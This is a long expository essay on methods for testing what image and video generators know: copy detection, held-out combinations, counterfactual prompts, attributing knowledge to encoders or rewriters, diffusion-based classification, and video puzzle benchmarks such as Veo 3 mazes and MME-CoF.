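The most direct test for copying is to look for the training images most similar to a generated picture, but it is hard to decide how similar a copy must be. When Nasr and colleagues searched a set of small photographs using a very strict distance limit, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies and green landscapes. They had to check instead whether a picture was unusually close to one training image compared with other similar ones.

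A shared caption can also make a new picture look memorised. A picture made from the caption "a red bus in the rain" will resemble the photograph with that caption more than random photographs, because both show a red bus. When Majhi and Bagchi tested images by ranking them against random ones, they got 596 false alarms from 2,365 images that the model had not memorised.

Their solution for a whole model is to compare the training images with an equal number of similar images that the model never saw. They count how many generated pictures are nearly identical to a training image and subtract the number nearly identical to an unseen one. Then they shuffle the labels "training" and "unseen" at random $B$ times and repeat the count. If $k$ of the shuffles give a result at least as high as the real labels, the probability of getting such a result by chance is at most

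$$p=\frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

This method wrongly flagged none of 24 models that copied essentially nothing. A more common measure, the share of generated pictures whose nearest real image is a training image, flagged seven of them. Those seven models' pictures did tend to be closer to training images than to other real images, but essentially none were copies.

For individual images, one test compared the model's output with its output for images known not to be memorised. The test confirmed copying for 36 of 61 images in a benchmark of images that Stable Diffusion is supposed to have memorised, with an expected false-alarm rate of at most 5%. A version designed to catch occasional copying confirmed 46. The others may still be copies that the test was too weak to confirm.

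All of these searches need the training images, which the developers of leading generators mostly keep private. Even with full access, a search for copies of whole images would miss a window and shadow copied into an otherwise new picture of a bathroom.

### Held-out combinations and the laws of motion

Researchers who train their own model can avoid searching the training set for copied images by leaving something out of it. If the training set contains red circles and blue squares but no red squares, the model can't copy a red square. Aerni and colleagues used this method in their test with made-up words, as did the most thorough study of this kind, which used video.

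Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on simulated clips of simple moving objects. In one task, a ball rolls at constant speed, and the generator must continue the clip from its first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed. When the ball's size and speed were within the training range, a large model trained on three million clips had an average speed error of 0.012. This is almost perfect, since the measurement method alone introduced an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, and neither more clips nor larger models reliably reduced it.

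The mistakes suggest that the models were imitating the most similar training clips. One model was trained on clips of very slow and very fast balls. Given a ball of medium speed, it tended to slow the ball down or speed it up until it moved like one in the training clips. Another model was trained only on clips of fast balls, rolling in both directions, and it sometimes made a slow ball reverse.

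After training on red balls and blue squares, a model that was shown a red square turned it into a ball as soon as it began generating its own frames. It also turned blue balls into squares, and these changes occurred in all 1,400 tests. Kang and colleagues tested other pairs of features in the same way and found that the models relied most on colour, then size, then speed, and least on shape.

A model that fails outside its training range can still get things right within it. Most questions about unstated details concern familiar kinds of objects and light, and the models handled new speeds well if the training set contained similar speeds both above and below them. The failure with the red square is more damaging, because the colour and shape were both familiar and the first three frames showed the square.

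Training on more combinations made this kind of failure much less common. Kang and colleagues simulated scenes in which a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. The four objects came from eight types, which makes 70 possible combinations, and the team kept ten of these for testing. People judged 67% of the videos of unseen combinations to be physically wrong when the model had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30 and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training clips also rose tenfold. A held-out combination has closer matches among 60 combinations than among six, so the model may have improved by learning better rules or by having better examples to imitate.

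Later studies have found similar limits in other video models. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested models that predict the results of actions such as pushing cubes or moving cloth, which did consistently worse in unfamiliar conditions. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that current video models do better when one law governs the motion than when the outcome of one law sets the starting point for another. Testing released generators outside their training range is difficult, partly because they often fail to produce the event at all. *PhysWeep* (2026) tried 110 times to generate a pendulum clip for such a test with LTX-Video, and one clip passed its checks.

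The failures aren't inevitable. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) describes a model with part of the mathematics of motion built in. The model computes positions from speeds and has to learn only the rest. The gap between its errors inside and outside the training range was less than a twentieth of the gap for an ordinary video diffusion model. Because the designers supplied part of the law, this result isn't evidence that ordinary generators discover laws by themselves.

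*ViDecide* (2026) comes closer to that. Its models learned to solve puzzles by generating videos of the solutions. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, they trained on puzzles with up to three boxes and were tested on puzzles with four and five. In FlowFree, a game about connecting coloured dots, they were tested on larger boards than those in training. Models that generated all frames together, as Kang and colleagues' models did, solved almost none of the test puzzles. Models that generated one frame at a time solved between 32% and 51%, and further training raised this to between 38% and 74%. No training video contained these solutions, but a larger puzzle uses the same moves as a smaller one, so this is easier than predicting a speed beyond any in the training set.

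### Prompts that contradict the usual case

Anyone with access to a generator can prompt it for a scene that is rarely photographed. The test set in *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) includes a butterfly swimming under the ocean and a full pepper shaker turned upside down with nothing coming out. A generator that could only reproduce familiar scenes would fail on these prompts.

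The computer scientist Ernest Davis has repeated a set of such prompts as OpenAI's systems have changed. For *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), he gave ChatGPT up to three tries at each picture and explained what was wrong after each failure. In November 2024 it failed on 11 of 17 prompts. By July 2025 it failed on four of those 11, along with one new prompt. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, but when asked for an aeroplane with eagle's wings instead of its own, it still drew both kinds.

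Drawing four ears on a rabbit shows that the generator can separate the number of ears from the rest of the animal. The prompt asked for the four ears, so the more interesting evidence is in the unstated details that change or should stay the same. Davis asked for a bicycle with no wheels, and the first picture had a broken chain as well as a front wheel. Two corrections didn't fix the chain. Davis concluded that the system had "no idea that a bicycle chain is cyclic". That is a strong conclusion from one prompt, but the broken chain suggests that the generator had learned how chains look on complete bicycles better than how a chain is put together.

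A larger test separates following an unusual instruction from working out its consequences. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) wrote three prompts for each of 1,092 scenarios. The first describes the normal world, the second changes a natural law and states the visible result, and the third changes the law without stating the result. In an invented example, the prompts might ask for a glass of iced water, a glass of water with ice at the bottom because ice is denser than water, and a glass of iced water in a world where ice is denser than water.

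All the generators did worse when the law changed, and worse still when they had to work out the result. One of the two judge models gave the open model SANA 1.5 a score of 0.82 in the normal world, 0.35 under the changed law with the result stated, and 0.23 without it stated. The best commercial generators, such as Google's Nano Banana Pro, dropped much less. The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, because a generator that scores below 0.5 on the normal version of a scenario gets zero on the other two.

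Lei and colleagues also suggest that stronger knowledge of the normal world makes it harder for a generator to draw a changed one, since some of the better generators did poorly on their measure of resistance to habit. But that measure divides the score on changed worlds by the square root of the score on the normal world, so if two generators do equally well on changed worlds, the one that does better on the normal world gets the lower rating. Their experiment with wording is more convincing. Replacing an object's common name with a description improved the pictures, which suggests that the name biases the generator towards the object's usual appearance.

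These prompts are most informative when the generator succeeds. Failure might mean that it can only reproduce familiar scenes, or that it has learned a true regularity, such as the number of legs on a horse, too firmly to override. Even recent systems have trouble with them. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Google's Gemini to change the number of legs on animals and reported that clear pictures were hard to get, though some of the rejected ones were just ambiguous or poorly drawn.

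### What a copied detail still shows

A copied picture is evidence that the network has stored an image and linked it to some words. If a person's name makes the generator reproduce one particular portrait, the generator associates the name with that face, or at least with that photograph. The new picture of Obama is better evidence of a link to the face itself, because the generator drew the face without copying the rest of any training image.

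A copied shadow is much weaker evidence of general knowledge. It is correct in the copied scene, but that gives no reason to expect the generator to move the shadow if the prompt puts the window on the other side.

The words that trigger a copy can also reveal a mistaken association. In Somepalli and colleagues' tests, adding the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced the same sofa about 20% of the time, presumably because sellers had advertised many different prints with one photograph of a living room. The team also shortened a prompt for Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* until only "painting" and "wave" remained, and the pictures still had a wave shaped like Hokusai's. The generator had learned what that wave looks like, but it associated it with words that fit thousands of other paintings.

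## Which part of the system supplied the knowledge

When ChatGPT draws people in coats on a Sydney street in July, its image generator may have learned nothing about southern winters. A language model may have added "a cool winter day" to the prompt, or the system may have fetched photographs of Sydney from the web. The picture is evidence of what the generator knows only if the detail came from the generator's own weights. Outsiders can't fully check where the detail came from in most commercial products, but experiments on open models show that facts pass between the parts of a system less easily than one might expect.

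### One prompt on its way to a picture

Suppose someone types "a street in Sydney in July", and neither a rewriter nor a web search supplies the season. The text encoder can still supply it. An encoder that is also a language model was trained on text that describes July as a winter month in Australia, so the numbers it computes for this prompt may resemble those for "a street in winter". The generator then needs to have learned only that people wear coats in winter. Alternatively, the generator may have learned from captioned photographs that people wear coats in Sydney in July. Its own weights link the city and month to the clothes only in this second case.

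The early stages can change the content of a picture. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers, a language model automatically revises the prompt, and programmers can read the revised version. The guide's example is a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves unclear which animal wears the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and also makes both animals cute and friendly. Someone who saw only the request and the picture might attribute these choices to the generator.

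The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which also reasons about a request before drawing, can change a picture much more. In a safety test, OpenAI gave the standard and thinking modes the same prompts, which were designed to produce forbidden images. Before any filtering, 22% of the standard mode's pictures broke the rules, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI says this is because it trained the thinking model to turn such requests into safe ones. Since the reasoning stage can replace the subject of a picture, it can also supply a detail such as the season.

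Newer versions still plan a scene before generating it, and Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that programmers can now set how much planning the model does.

Google's current main image model is Nano Banana 2.1. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes web search as an optional tool that programmers can add to a request. One sample prompt tells the model to find accurate pictures of a resplendent quetzal, a Central American bird, before drawing it. Schmid (2026), in *Developer Guide*, explains that the previous version, Nano Banana 2, can use photographs from the web as visual context while it generates. Without search, a system can still have other help, such as the reasoning stage Google describes in Nano Banana Pro.

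### Drawing from inside the text encoder

A text encoder processes a prompt in layers, each of which updates the numbers from the one before. The generator normally receives only the last layer's output. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, gave it the output of earlier layers instead, to see what it would draw. If $h^l$ stands for the numbers after layer $l$, the picture is

$$I_l=\mathrm{Diff}\left(\mathrm{LN}(h^l)\right)$$

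Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the rescaling that the encoder normally applies at the end, and $\mathrm{Diff}$ is the diffusion model. The method needs no extra training.

The researchers tried this on two open systems, Deep Floyd and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Deep Floyd's encoder is T5, a language model. When the prompt named a common animal such as a kangaroo, the right animal often appeared by layer 8 of 24. A rarer animal, such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, usually appeared only in the top layers. Earlier layers typically produced some other animal, then one of the right broad kind, such as a mammal. Portraits of celebrities developed similarly, with a human figure first and a recognisable face only near the end.

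By contrast, with Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, the first meaningful picture already looked much like the final animal, and later layers mainly refined it. Toker and colleagues conclude that some knowledge is spread over many layers, contrary to research that places facts in particular layers of a language model.

The experiment shows at which layer the encoder's output becomes good enough for the generator to draw a dik-dik, but not which of the two supplied the information about the animal's appearance. T5 learned from text, so the generator must have learned to draw the fur and the eyes. T5 may have contributed a description, such as "small antelope", or only a clear label that the generator had learned to connect with pictures of dik-diks. The picture would improve from layer to layer in either case.

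A bad picture from an early layer is also hard to interpret. The generator learned to read only the last layer's output, so an earlier layer may contain information in a form that the generator can't use. A good picture is more informative and can help explain failures. When the systems failed on prompts about coloured objects or simple relations, an earlier layer had produced a correct picture in about 80% of cases. In those cases, the encoder had evidently represented the scene correctly before its later layers distorted it.

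This seldom happened with famous people and rare animals. Toker and colleagues presume that the system mostly lacks the information in such cases. That seems likely, but the information could be missing from either the encoder or the generator.

### What training on text does for pictures

In a unified multimodal model, the same network may learn from both text and images, so the boundary between encoder and generator is less clear. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* measured what text contributes by training models on a fixed 50 billion tokens of image data plus between zero and 200 billion tokens of web text. The error in predicting images fell as the amount of text grew, even when the model received no prompt.

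The result without prompts is surprising, because the text can't have helped by making requests easier to understand. It must have changed how the network processes images. Training on text may teach the network facts about the world that also help it predict pictures. The researchers favour a similar explanation, that language captures a structure of the world that images share.

Another of their experiments makes that explanation doubtful. They replaced the web text with artificial text in which every word was a single letter repeated a few times, and this lowered the image error more than real text did. Such text contains no facts, so a lower error is not in itself evidence that facts moved from text to images. Perhaps even trivial text teaches a network some generally useful operation, such as looking back at what came before. Real text may add facts as well, but it also takes up some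 of the network's limited capacity, leaving less for images. The total error doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

The same researchers got clearer evidence from computer-rendered scenes of simple objects. They reversed their experiment with yellow objects, in which a model learned to draw the colour but not to answer questions about it. This time they removed a concept from the drawing examples and kept it in the captioning and question-answering examples. They then compared the model's drawings with those of a model trained without the concept in any task.

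The model that had read about the concept drew spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects more accurately than the model with no training on them, but did no better on colours and shapes. When both models later learned to draw the missing colours and shapes, training in reading pictures gave no head start on colours and only a slight one on shapes. Training in drawing, however, had given a clear head start on questions about both.

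One possible reason is that a large cube or a fifth object requires only a new arrangement of things the model can already draw, while yellow requires pixel values it has not been trained to produce. Relations may have been easier still because the researchers removed them by searching for the words, so pictures with the missing layout could remain in the drawing examples under other descriptions. For instance, a picture of one object behind and to the right of another could also be described as showing the second in front and to the left of the first.

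A correct layout in a unified model's picture may therefore owe something to what the model learned by reading images, while a correct colour more probably comes from practice in drawing. These were small models and very simple scenes, though, and the design of the network matters a great deal. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, trained models to read and draw images in three different designs:

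- When text and all images passed through the same weights, learning both tasks improved reading but harmed drawing. A score that predicts how much people like the pictures fell from 7.05 to 5.92.
- When all images passed through a separate branch, learning both tasks improved drawing, from 58 to 63 on a test of following prompts, but harmed reading.
- When only the images being generated had their own branch, the model did well at both.

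Using the last design, Wu and colleagues found that learning to read and learning to draw helped each other in vector graphics and in tasks about three-dimensional space. The label "unified" therefore doesn't show whether a model can use what it has learned in other tasks when it draws.

### Facts that stay on the language side

Li and colleagues, and Aerni and colleagues, showed that models can draw facts they can't state, but models can also fail to draw facts they can state. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) taught models written facts about fictional people, such as Kaelorix, a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. They trained only the language side of each model and checked in writing that it had learned the facts. They then asked for pictures. A prompt might request Kaelorix's favourite fruit without naming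 it.

The models rarely drew the right thing. BAGEL succeeded 10% of the time, the image generator Qwen-Image 13% and Janus-Pro 3%. Blip3o did best, at 20%. Some of these successes may be luck, since strawberries are a fairly obvious fruit to draw.

When BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before drawing, its score rose to 63%. The model already contained the fact, and the generator could use it once it appeared as text. The improvement was much smaller, from 0% to 15%, when the prompt described a person's attributes and the model had to draw the person. Similarly, a language model trained on "A is B" often can't work out that B is A.

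Blip3o may do better because it has a row of extra tokens that collect information from the language model for the generator. Niu and colleagues translated these tokens back into words for the prompt about Kaelorix's fruit. Words for the boy's age and sex became prominent in the middle of the row, and words for strawberries became most probable at the end. The language side had apparently retrieved the identity of the fruit before the generator began producing the image.

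The team found the same pattern in reasoning. When the prompt gave the number of objects as simple arithmetic, such as 3 − 2 erasers, BAGEL drew the right number 7% of the time without written reasoning and 60% of the time with it. The researchers then collected pictures that BAGEL had made with reasoning, kept those BAGEL judged correct, and trained it to produce them straight from the prompt. After this training, it got 29% right without written reasoning. A model can therefore draw a correct detail directly because its weights contain a skill it learned from pictures made with reasoning, rather than from photographs.

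### Editing a fact and looking for it in the picture

Kaelorix was new to the models, so the generator had no conflicting association from training. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, changed facts that models had already learned. Their benchmark, UniKE, covers 2,971 subjects. In one example, they alter the weights of a model's language side so that it completes a sentence about the colour of apples with "blue", then ask for a picture of an apple. The prompts never mention the old or the new answer, so a blue apple can't come from the wording.

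The team compares a success rate of about 92% in text with at most 18.5% in pictures, but the two figures come from different models, and the first covers only one kind of edit. The table allows a fairer comparison because it shows percentages for three models after the same editing method, PMET.

| Model | New answer in text | New fact in picture | New fact in written reasoning | New fact in picture after reasoning |
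|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |

The gap is still large, but not all of it is between language and images. The text score counts an edit as successful if the model's most probable next token is the first token of the new answer, usually when completing the same sentence used for the edit. When the researchers placed the edited object in a realistic scene, the text score for attributes such as colour and material fell by about 70%. Many of the edits changed how the model completed one sentence more than they changed its output about apples in general, so an ordinary request for a picture might not activate them at all.

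Some knowledge is also lost in the drawing step. After reasoning, the models stated the new fact about half the time, but far fewer of their pictures showed it. Some facts are also hard to draw. A new occupation can appear as a uniform, but a picture of a building seldom shows who designed it.

Gao and colleagues also looked for the point where the edit gets lost. They gave the edited and unedited versions of a model the same neutral prompt and compared the numbers that the language side passes on. For two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$, their measure of change is

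$$\Delta(a,b)=1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The measure of change is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Averaged over the tokens of the prompt, the change was 0.139 in BLIP3o-4B, 0.038 in OmniGen2 and 0.003 in Ovis-U1. Ovis-U1 also compresses its language model's output before the generator receives it, which may filter out more of the edit. A further analysis indicated that most of the loss occurs before the generator starts.

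Letting the models write out the fact first increased the change at the generator's input about ninefold in Ovis-U1, fivefold in OmniGen2 and twofold in BLIP3o-4B. The pictures also improved most in Ovis-U1 and least in BLIP3o-4B. This fits the idea that a fact reaches the picture more easily as words than as a slight shift in the activations. But any added text would change the input, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

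When a model draws a correct detail without a rewriter or written reasoning, these experiments give some reason to think the knowledge came from the image side, since facts from the language side so often fail to appear in the picture. That reason is weaker for facts learned in the model's main training. Both teams added new facts to finished models, and a fact that appeared thousands of times in the main training, in both text and captions, may be much better connected to the generator.

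### Assigning the credit

Researchers can learn most about the rewriter and the search tool by testing all four combinations of the two switched on and off. Suppose that a system draws coats in 14 of 20 pictures of Sydney in July with both on, in 13 with only search off, in 13 with only the rewriter off, and in 3 with both off. Then either the rewriter or search can supply the season when the other is missing, and the generator supplies little. Switching off only one at a time would make it look as if neither mattered.

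If researchers can't switch off the rewriter, they can read the revised prompts and set aside every picture whose prompt mentions coats, cold or winter. Sending one fixed prompt to the generator many times is better still, because a rewriter may produce a different text each time. To compare January with July, researchers then need two fixed prompts that differ only in the month.

Separating the text encoder from the generator is harder. Researchers can't simply swap encoders, because a generator is trained to use the output of a particular one. They would have to train two generators on the same captioned images, each with a different frozen encoder. If only the generator whose encoder was trained on more text draws a carnation for "the plant often gifted on Mother's Day", the encoder is the likely source of that knowledge. But a better encoder may also convey every prompt more clearly,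 so researchers should check, as in *WISE*, that both generators do equally well when the prompt names the carnation.

Some details can't come from the encoder alone. The prompt "a white bathtub next to a window" doesn't specify which side the window is on, and the encoder produces the same numbers for it every time. In a diffusion model, the starting noise helps determine whether the window appears on the left or the right. If the bathtub's shadow falls on the side away from the window in both cases, the generator must have matched the shadow to the window. The encoder could at most have passed on a general rule that shadows fall away from light, which the generator would still have to apply.

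By contrast, the prompt fully determines the season in Sydney, so any part of the system that reads the prompt could have worked it out. Details that depend on how a particular picture turns out are much better evidence about the generator than details that follow from the prompt. This argument fails if a reasoning stage has already specified those details, for example by writing "window on the left, shadow on the right".

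A stricter test uses no text. Han and colleagues' small network learned to place a pole's shadow opposite the sun without any captions, so a text encoder could not have supplied that knowledge. Large generators can often run on an empty prompt, but researchers would have to keep generating images until some happened to contain a window and a shadow.

### What outsiders can't find out

With open weights, researchers can record all the text and activations that pass between the parts. Toker et al. and Gao et al. both depended on this. Users of closed products have to rely on the settings the company offers and what it publishes.

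Some settings help narrow down which part of the system supplied the knowledge. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes how to call the image model directly, which bypasses the language model that revises prompts in conversations. Google's users can leave search out of the request. But a direct call to OpenAI's newest model still includes any planning the model does before it draws. A programmer can request less planning but can't verify how much remains.

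OpenAI has also not disclosed how its image models are built. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that the company declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, predicts tokens in order or combines the two. OpenAI's *Jetzt neu*, the German version of its 2025 announcement of image generation in GPT-4o, says that building the image generator into the language model let GPT-4o connect its knowledge of text and images. One sample picture in the announcement shows a whiteboard diagram of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, feeding a diffusion model. The prompt had dictated the diagram, so it is at best a hint about the real design.

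A careful outsider testing a closed product can show that the image model draws coats when asked for Sydney in July, even when the system runs no search and no visible prompt mentions winter. That is enough to predict what the model will draw for similar requests. But the outsider can't tell whether the model learned about southern winters from photographs or from text, because only the company knows what each part was trained on and what passes between the parts.

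## Likelihoods, visual tasks and light retraining

Researchers can also test what a generator has learned without relying on the ordinary pictures it makes. They can measure how well it removes noise from a picture that someone else made, give it a puzzle and ask for the solution as a video, or retrain it slightly so that it outputs a map of distances instead of a photograph. These methods can reveal abilities that don't show in ordinary pictures. But a good score may also come from a lucky attempt, outside help or the retraining itself.

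### Finding the caption that fits a picture

A diffusion model normally turns a caption into a picture. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used one to choose a caption for an existing picture. They added noise to the picture, gave the model each possible caption in turn, and chose the caption with which it predicted the noise best:

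$$\hat y=\arg\min_{y}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\|^2$$

The justification is Bayes' rule. If all the captions are equally probable beforehand, the best caption is the one that makes the picture most probable. That probability, called the likelihood, is too hard to compute exactly for a diffusion model, but the average denoising error can be used instead. A lower error means a higher likelihood.

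Suppose the picture is a photograph of a donkey and the captions are "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a donkey". The table shows invented errors for four patterns of noise.

| Noise pattern | Error with "horse" | Error with "donkey" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.212 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.144 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.176 | 0.177 | −0.001 |
| **Average** | **0.210** | **0.207** | **0.003** |

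The rule chooses "donkey", whose average error is lower. The caption changes the error much less than the noise does, so both captions should be tested on the same noise. If "horse" had been paired only with patterns 2 and 4, and "donkey" only with 1 and 3, the averages would have been 0.162 and 0.254, and the rule would have chosen "horse". Li and colleagues saw the same thing in real errors for a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, with "Samoyed" as the wrong caption.

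With this method, Stable Diffusion 2.0 chose the right one of 1,000 categories for 61.4% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection. That was a strong result in 2023 for a model not trained as a classifier. One small CLIP model scored 58.2% and a larger one 76.8%. But the method took about 1,000 seconds per photograph.

To get the same knowledge from Stable Diffusion's pictures, the team also had it generate examples of each category and trained an ordinary classifier on them. The classifier recognised only 18.9% of the real photographs. Not all of that gap comes from what the pictures leave out. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification*, reached 71.4% by comparing photographs with generated examples. However, they used a newer generator and compared the images using DINOv2, a separate network that already recognises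 images well, so their score doesn't measure the generator alone.

A harder test, Winoground, uses pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model passes if it chooses the right caption for both pictures. Stable Diffusion passed 38.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 89.5% for people. The CLIP model that supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder passed 33% of the time. Since the two share a text encoder, the difference probably comes from how the generator connects words to parts of an image. This comparison can separate the encoder's contribution from the generator's without training two generators.

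### What the denoising error rewards

Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, applied much the same method to Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. One of their tests used pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Imagen chose the caption that matched the shape 84% of the time, compared with 52% for CLIP. A model that relied only on small patches of texture would have done badly, so this is some evidence that Imagen uses the layout of the whole picture.

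In another test, each picture showed two simple objects, such as a small yellow sphere and a large grey cube. Imagen always scored a caption with the right colours above one with the colours swapped, while CLIP did little better than chance. But when the captions mentioned only one object, as in "a yellow sphere" and "a grey sphere", Imagen's accuracy fell to 73%. It often chose the colour of the larger object.

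Clark and Jaini suggest that the word "grey" helps the model remove noise from the cube's many pixels, even though the caption applies it to the sphere. The method therefore picks the caption most useful for denoising, which isn't always the true one. Like the training error, it favours large areas, which could easily distort a test of something as small as a jersey number.

The style of the picture matters too. In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on ten collections of images. Version 3 was much better at drawing. When prompts specified the position of one object relative to another, three human judges unanimously accepted 113 of its 400 pictures, compared with 6 of 400 from version 1.5. Yet version 3 was worse at choosing captions. Its accuracy was 39%, compared with 43%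 for the earlier versions.

Version 3 seems to have scored poorly because it has trouble with unfamiliar kinds of images. All three versions did well on correct pictures they generated themselves and worse on pictures from the other versions, and version 3's accuracy dropped the most. Jeong and colleagues recovered much of its lost accuracy on real photographs by changing how much each noise level counted, so version 3 had evidently learned more about the photographs than its first scores reflected. They used 5% of the test data to choose the weights.

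A model's success with its own pictures is weaker evidence than it looks. When a model generates a picture from the prompt "a parking meter left of a teddy bear", it already assigns that picture a high probability given those words. Choosing the same words for the picture afterward shows that the model is consistent, but the evidence that it has connected "left" with the correct side comes from the human judges, who removed the incorrect pictures.

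### Possible and impossible videos

Denoising errors can also test knowledge that is hard to put into a caption. In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) rendered pairs of short videos that looked alike, except that one obeyed the laws of physics and the other broke them, for example with a ball that bounced too high or a shadow that pointed the wrong way. They added the same noise to both videos and counted how often a video generator had a lower denoising error on the impossible one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

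The twelve open models tested had average error rates between 43.6% and 60.8%, so even the best was only slightly better than chance. Error rates varied widely between the twelve kinds of scene. Wan2.1-14B was wrong on 13% of comparisons with swinging pendulums and 15% with falling droplets, but 62% with sliding blocks. It was wrong on 17% of comparisons in one of the two sets of shadow videos and 60% in the other, so a researcher's conclusion about whether the model had learned how shadows behave could depend on which set they used.

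The results for waving cloth are even harder to interpret. Eight of the twelve models were wrong between 77% and 84% of the time. A model that had learned nothing about cloth should be wrong about half the time, so something must have made the impossible videos easier to denoise. Yuan and colleagues kept the camera, lighting and textures the same within each pair, but one video can still be easier to denoise than the other. If the impossible version has no shadow, for example, the model has one less thing to predict.

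The same problem can produce good scores. Some of the impossible videos contain sudden jumps, such as an object that teleports. A model could reject these even if it had learned only that things change smoothly between frames, and nothing about gravity or momentum. A stricter test would pair each correct video with one that is just as smooth but has, say, the wrong acceleration.

Yuan and colleagues found that their ranking of the models agreed well with people's judgements of how physically correct the videos the models generated were. This supports using the average to compare models, but it is weaker evidence that any one model has learned a particular law.

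### Puzzles solved by making a video

Measuring denoising errors requires access to the network, which companies rarely give for their best models, but anyone can set those models a task. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Google's video generator Veo 3. The model received a starting image and a written instruction, and produced an eight-second video. In one task, the image showed a maze and the instruction was to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one.

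The team, from Google DeepMind, analysed 18,384 videos and reports that Veo 3 could do many things that nobody had trained it to do:

- It solved 78% of mazes on a 5×5 grid within ten attempts. Its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%.
- It picked out the animals in a picture and lined them up in a row, with the right number in up to 93% of cases within ten attempts.
- It coloured in the separate objects in simple photographs. Its best frames in ten attempts scored 0.74 on a measure of overlap with the correct areas, where 1 is perfect.
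- It traced the edges in photographs with a score of 0.77, also the best of ten attempts, compared with 0.90 for a specialised system.

Allowing ten attempts greatly raises the success rate. If every maze were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that solved a maze on 14% of attempts would succeed at least once in ten attempts 78% of the time, because $1-0.86^{10}\approx0.78$. One success in ten attempts is still evidence of an ability if a correct path is very unlikely to appear by luck. It would be almost no evidence in a multiple-choice test with three options, where ten random guesses include the right answer 98% of the time.

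The visual analogies did have three options, so the team reported results for single attempts. A typical analogy shows an object before and after a change, and the model must apply the same change to another object. Veo 3 did well when the change was in colour or size, but worse than guessing when it was a reflection or a rotation. The team attributes the worse-than-guessing results to a systematic bias, so Veo 3 was apparently repeating the same kind of mistake.

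Small changes to a task also had large effects. Veo 3 separated objects better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, perhaps because film-makers often use green screens. In a test of completing symmetrical patterns, the best prompt wording scored up to 64 percentage points higher than the worst. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what the model can do, and refer to Firestone's distinction between performance and competence.

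That conclusion holds only if the video generator itself found the solutions. Veo 3 comes with a prompt rewriter, which the team thinks probably solved their Sudoku puzzle. They checked that another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, couldn't reliably solve the mazes and some other key tasks from the images. But when they gave Gemini the mazes as text, it did better than Veo 3 on the small ones. The check is therefore reassuring only if the rewriter can't turn a picture of a maze into accurate text.

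The following month, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) replied with *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* They built a benchmark, MME-CoF, from 59 problems in twelve categories, including geometry, physics and medical images. They tested six video generators with six videos per problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the results from 0 to 4. OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, and Veo 3 averaged 1.45. Guo and colleagues conclude that video generators are "not yet reliable" at solving such problems by themselves.

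The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues mostly asked whether Veo 3 could ever solve a problem, while Guo and colleagues asked how well video generators do on average, and on harder problems. Guo and colleagues also found that Veo 3 could follow short paths with few turns but failed on long paths with many. Their overall score includes qualities besides the solution, such as whether the camera stays still. Sora 2 scored 2.32 for visual stability but only 0.59 for following the instructions, and the second score is a better guide to whether it solved the problem.

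Some of the failures are weak evidence of what the model had learned. When the task was to count objects, Veo 3 often moved or changed them during the video, so its wrong counts may not show that it was unable to count. Other failures are more revealing. Veo 3 sometimes produced a new object instead of working out how to move an existing one, as when it made a second cucumber appear. The video looked plausible, but producing it didn't require the planning that the task was meant to test.

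Both studies are more than a year old, so the failures they report may not be limits of current video generators. Veo 3 came out about half a year after Veo 2 and solved more than five times as many of the small mazes. The successes stay relevant longer because they show that training on video can produce these abilities. The main doubt about them is whether the training videos included similar puzzles, which outsiders can't check.

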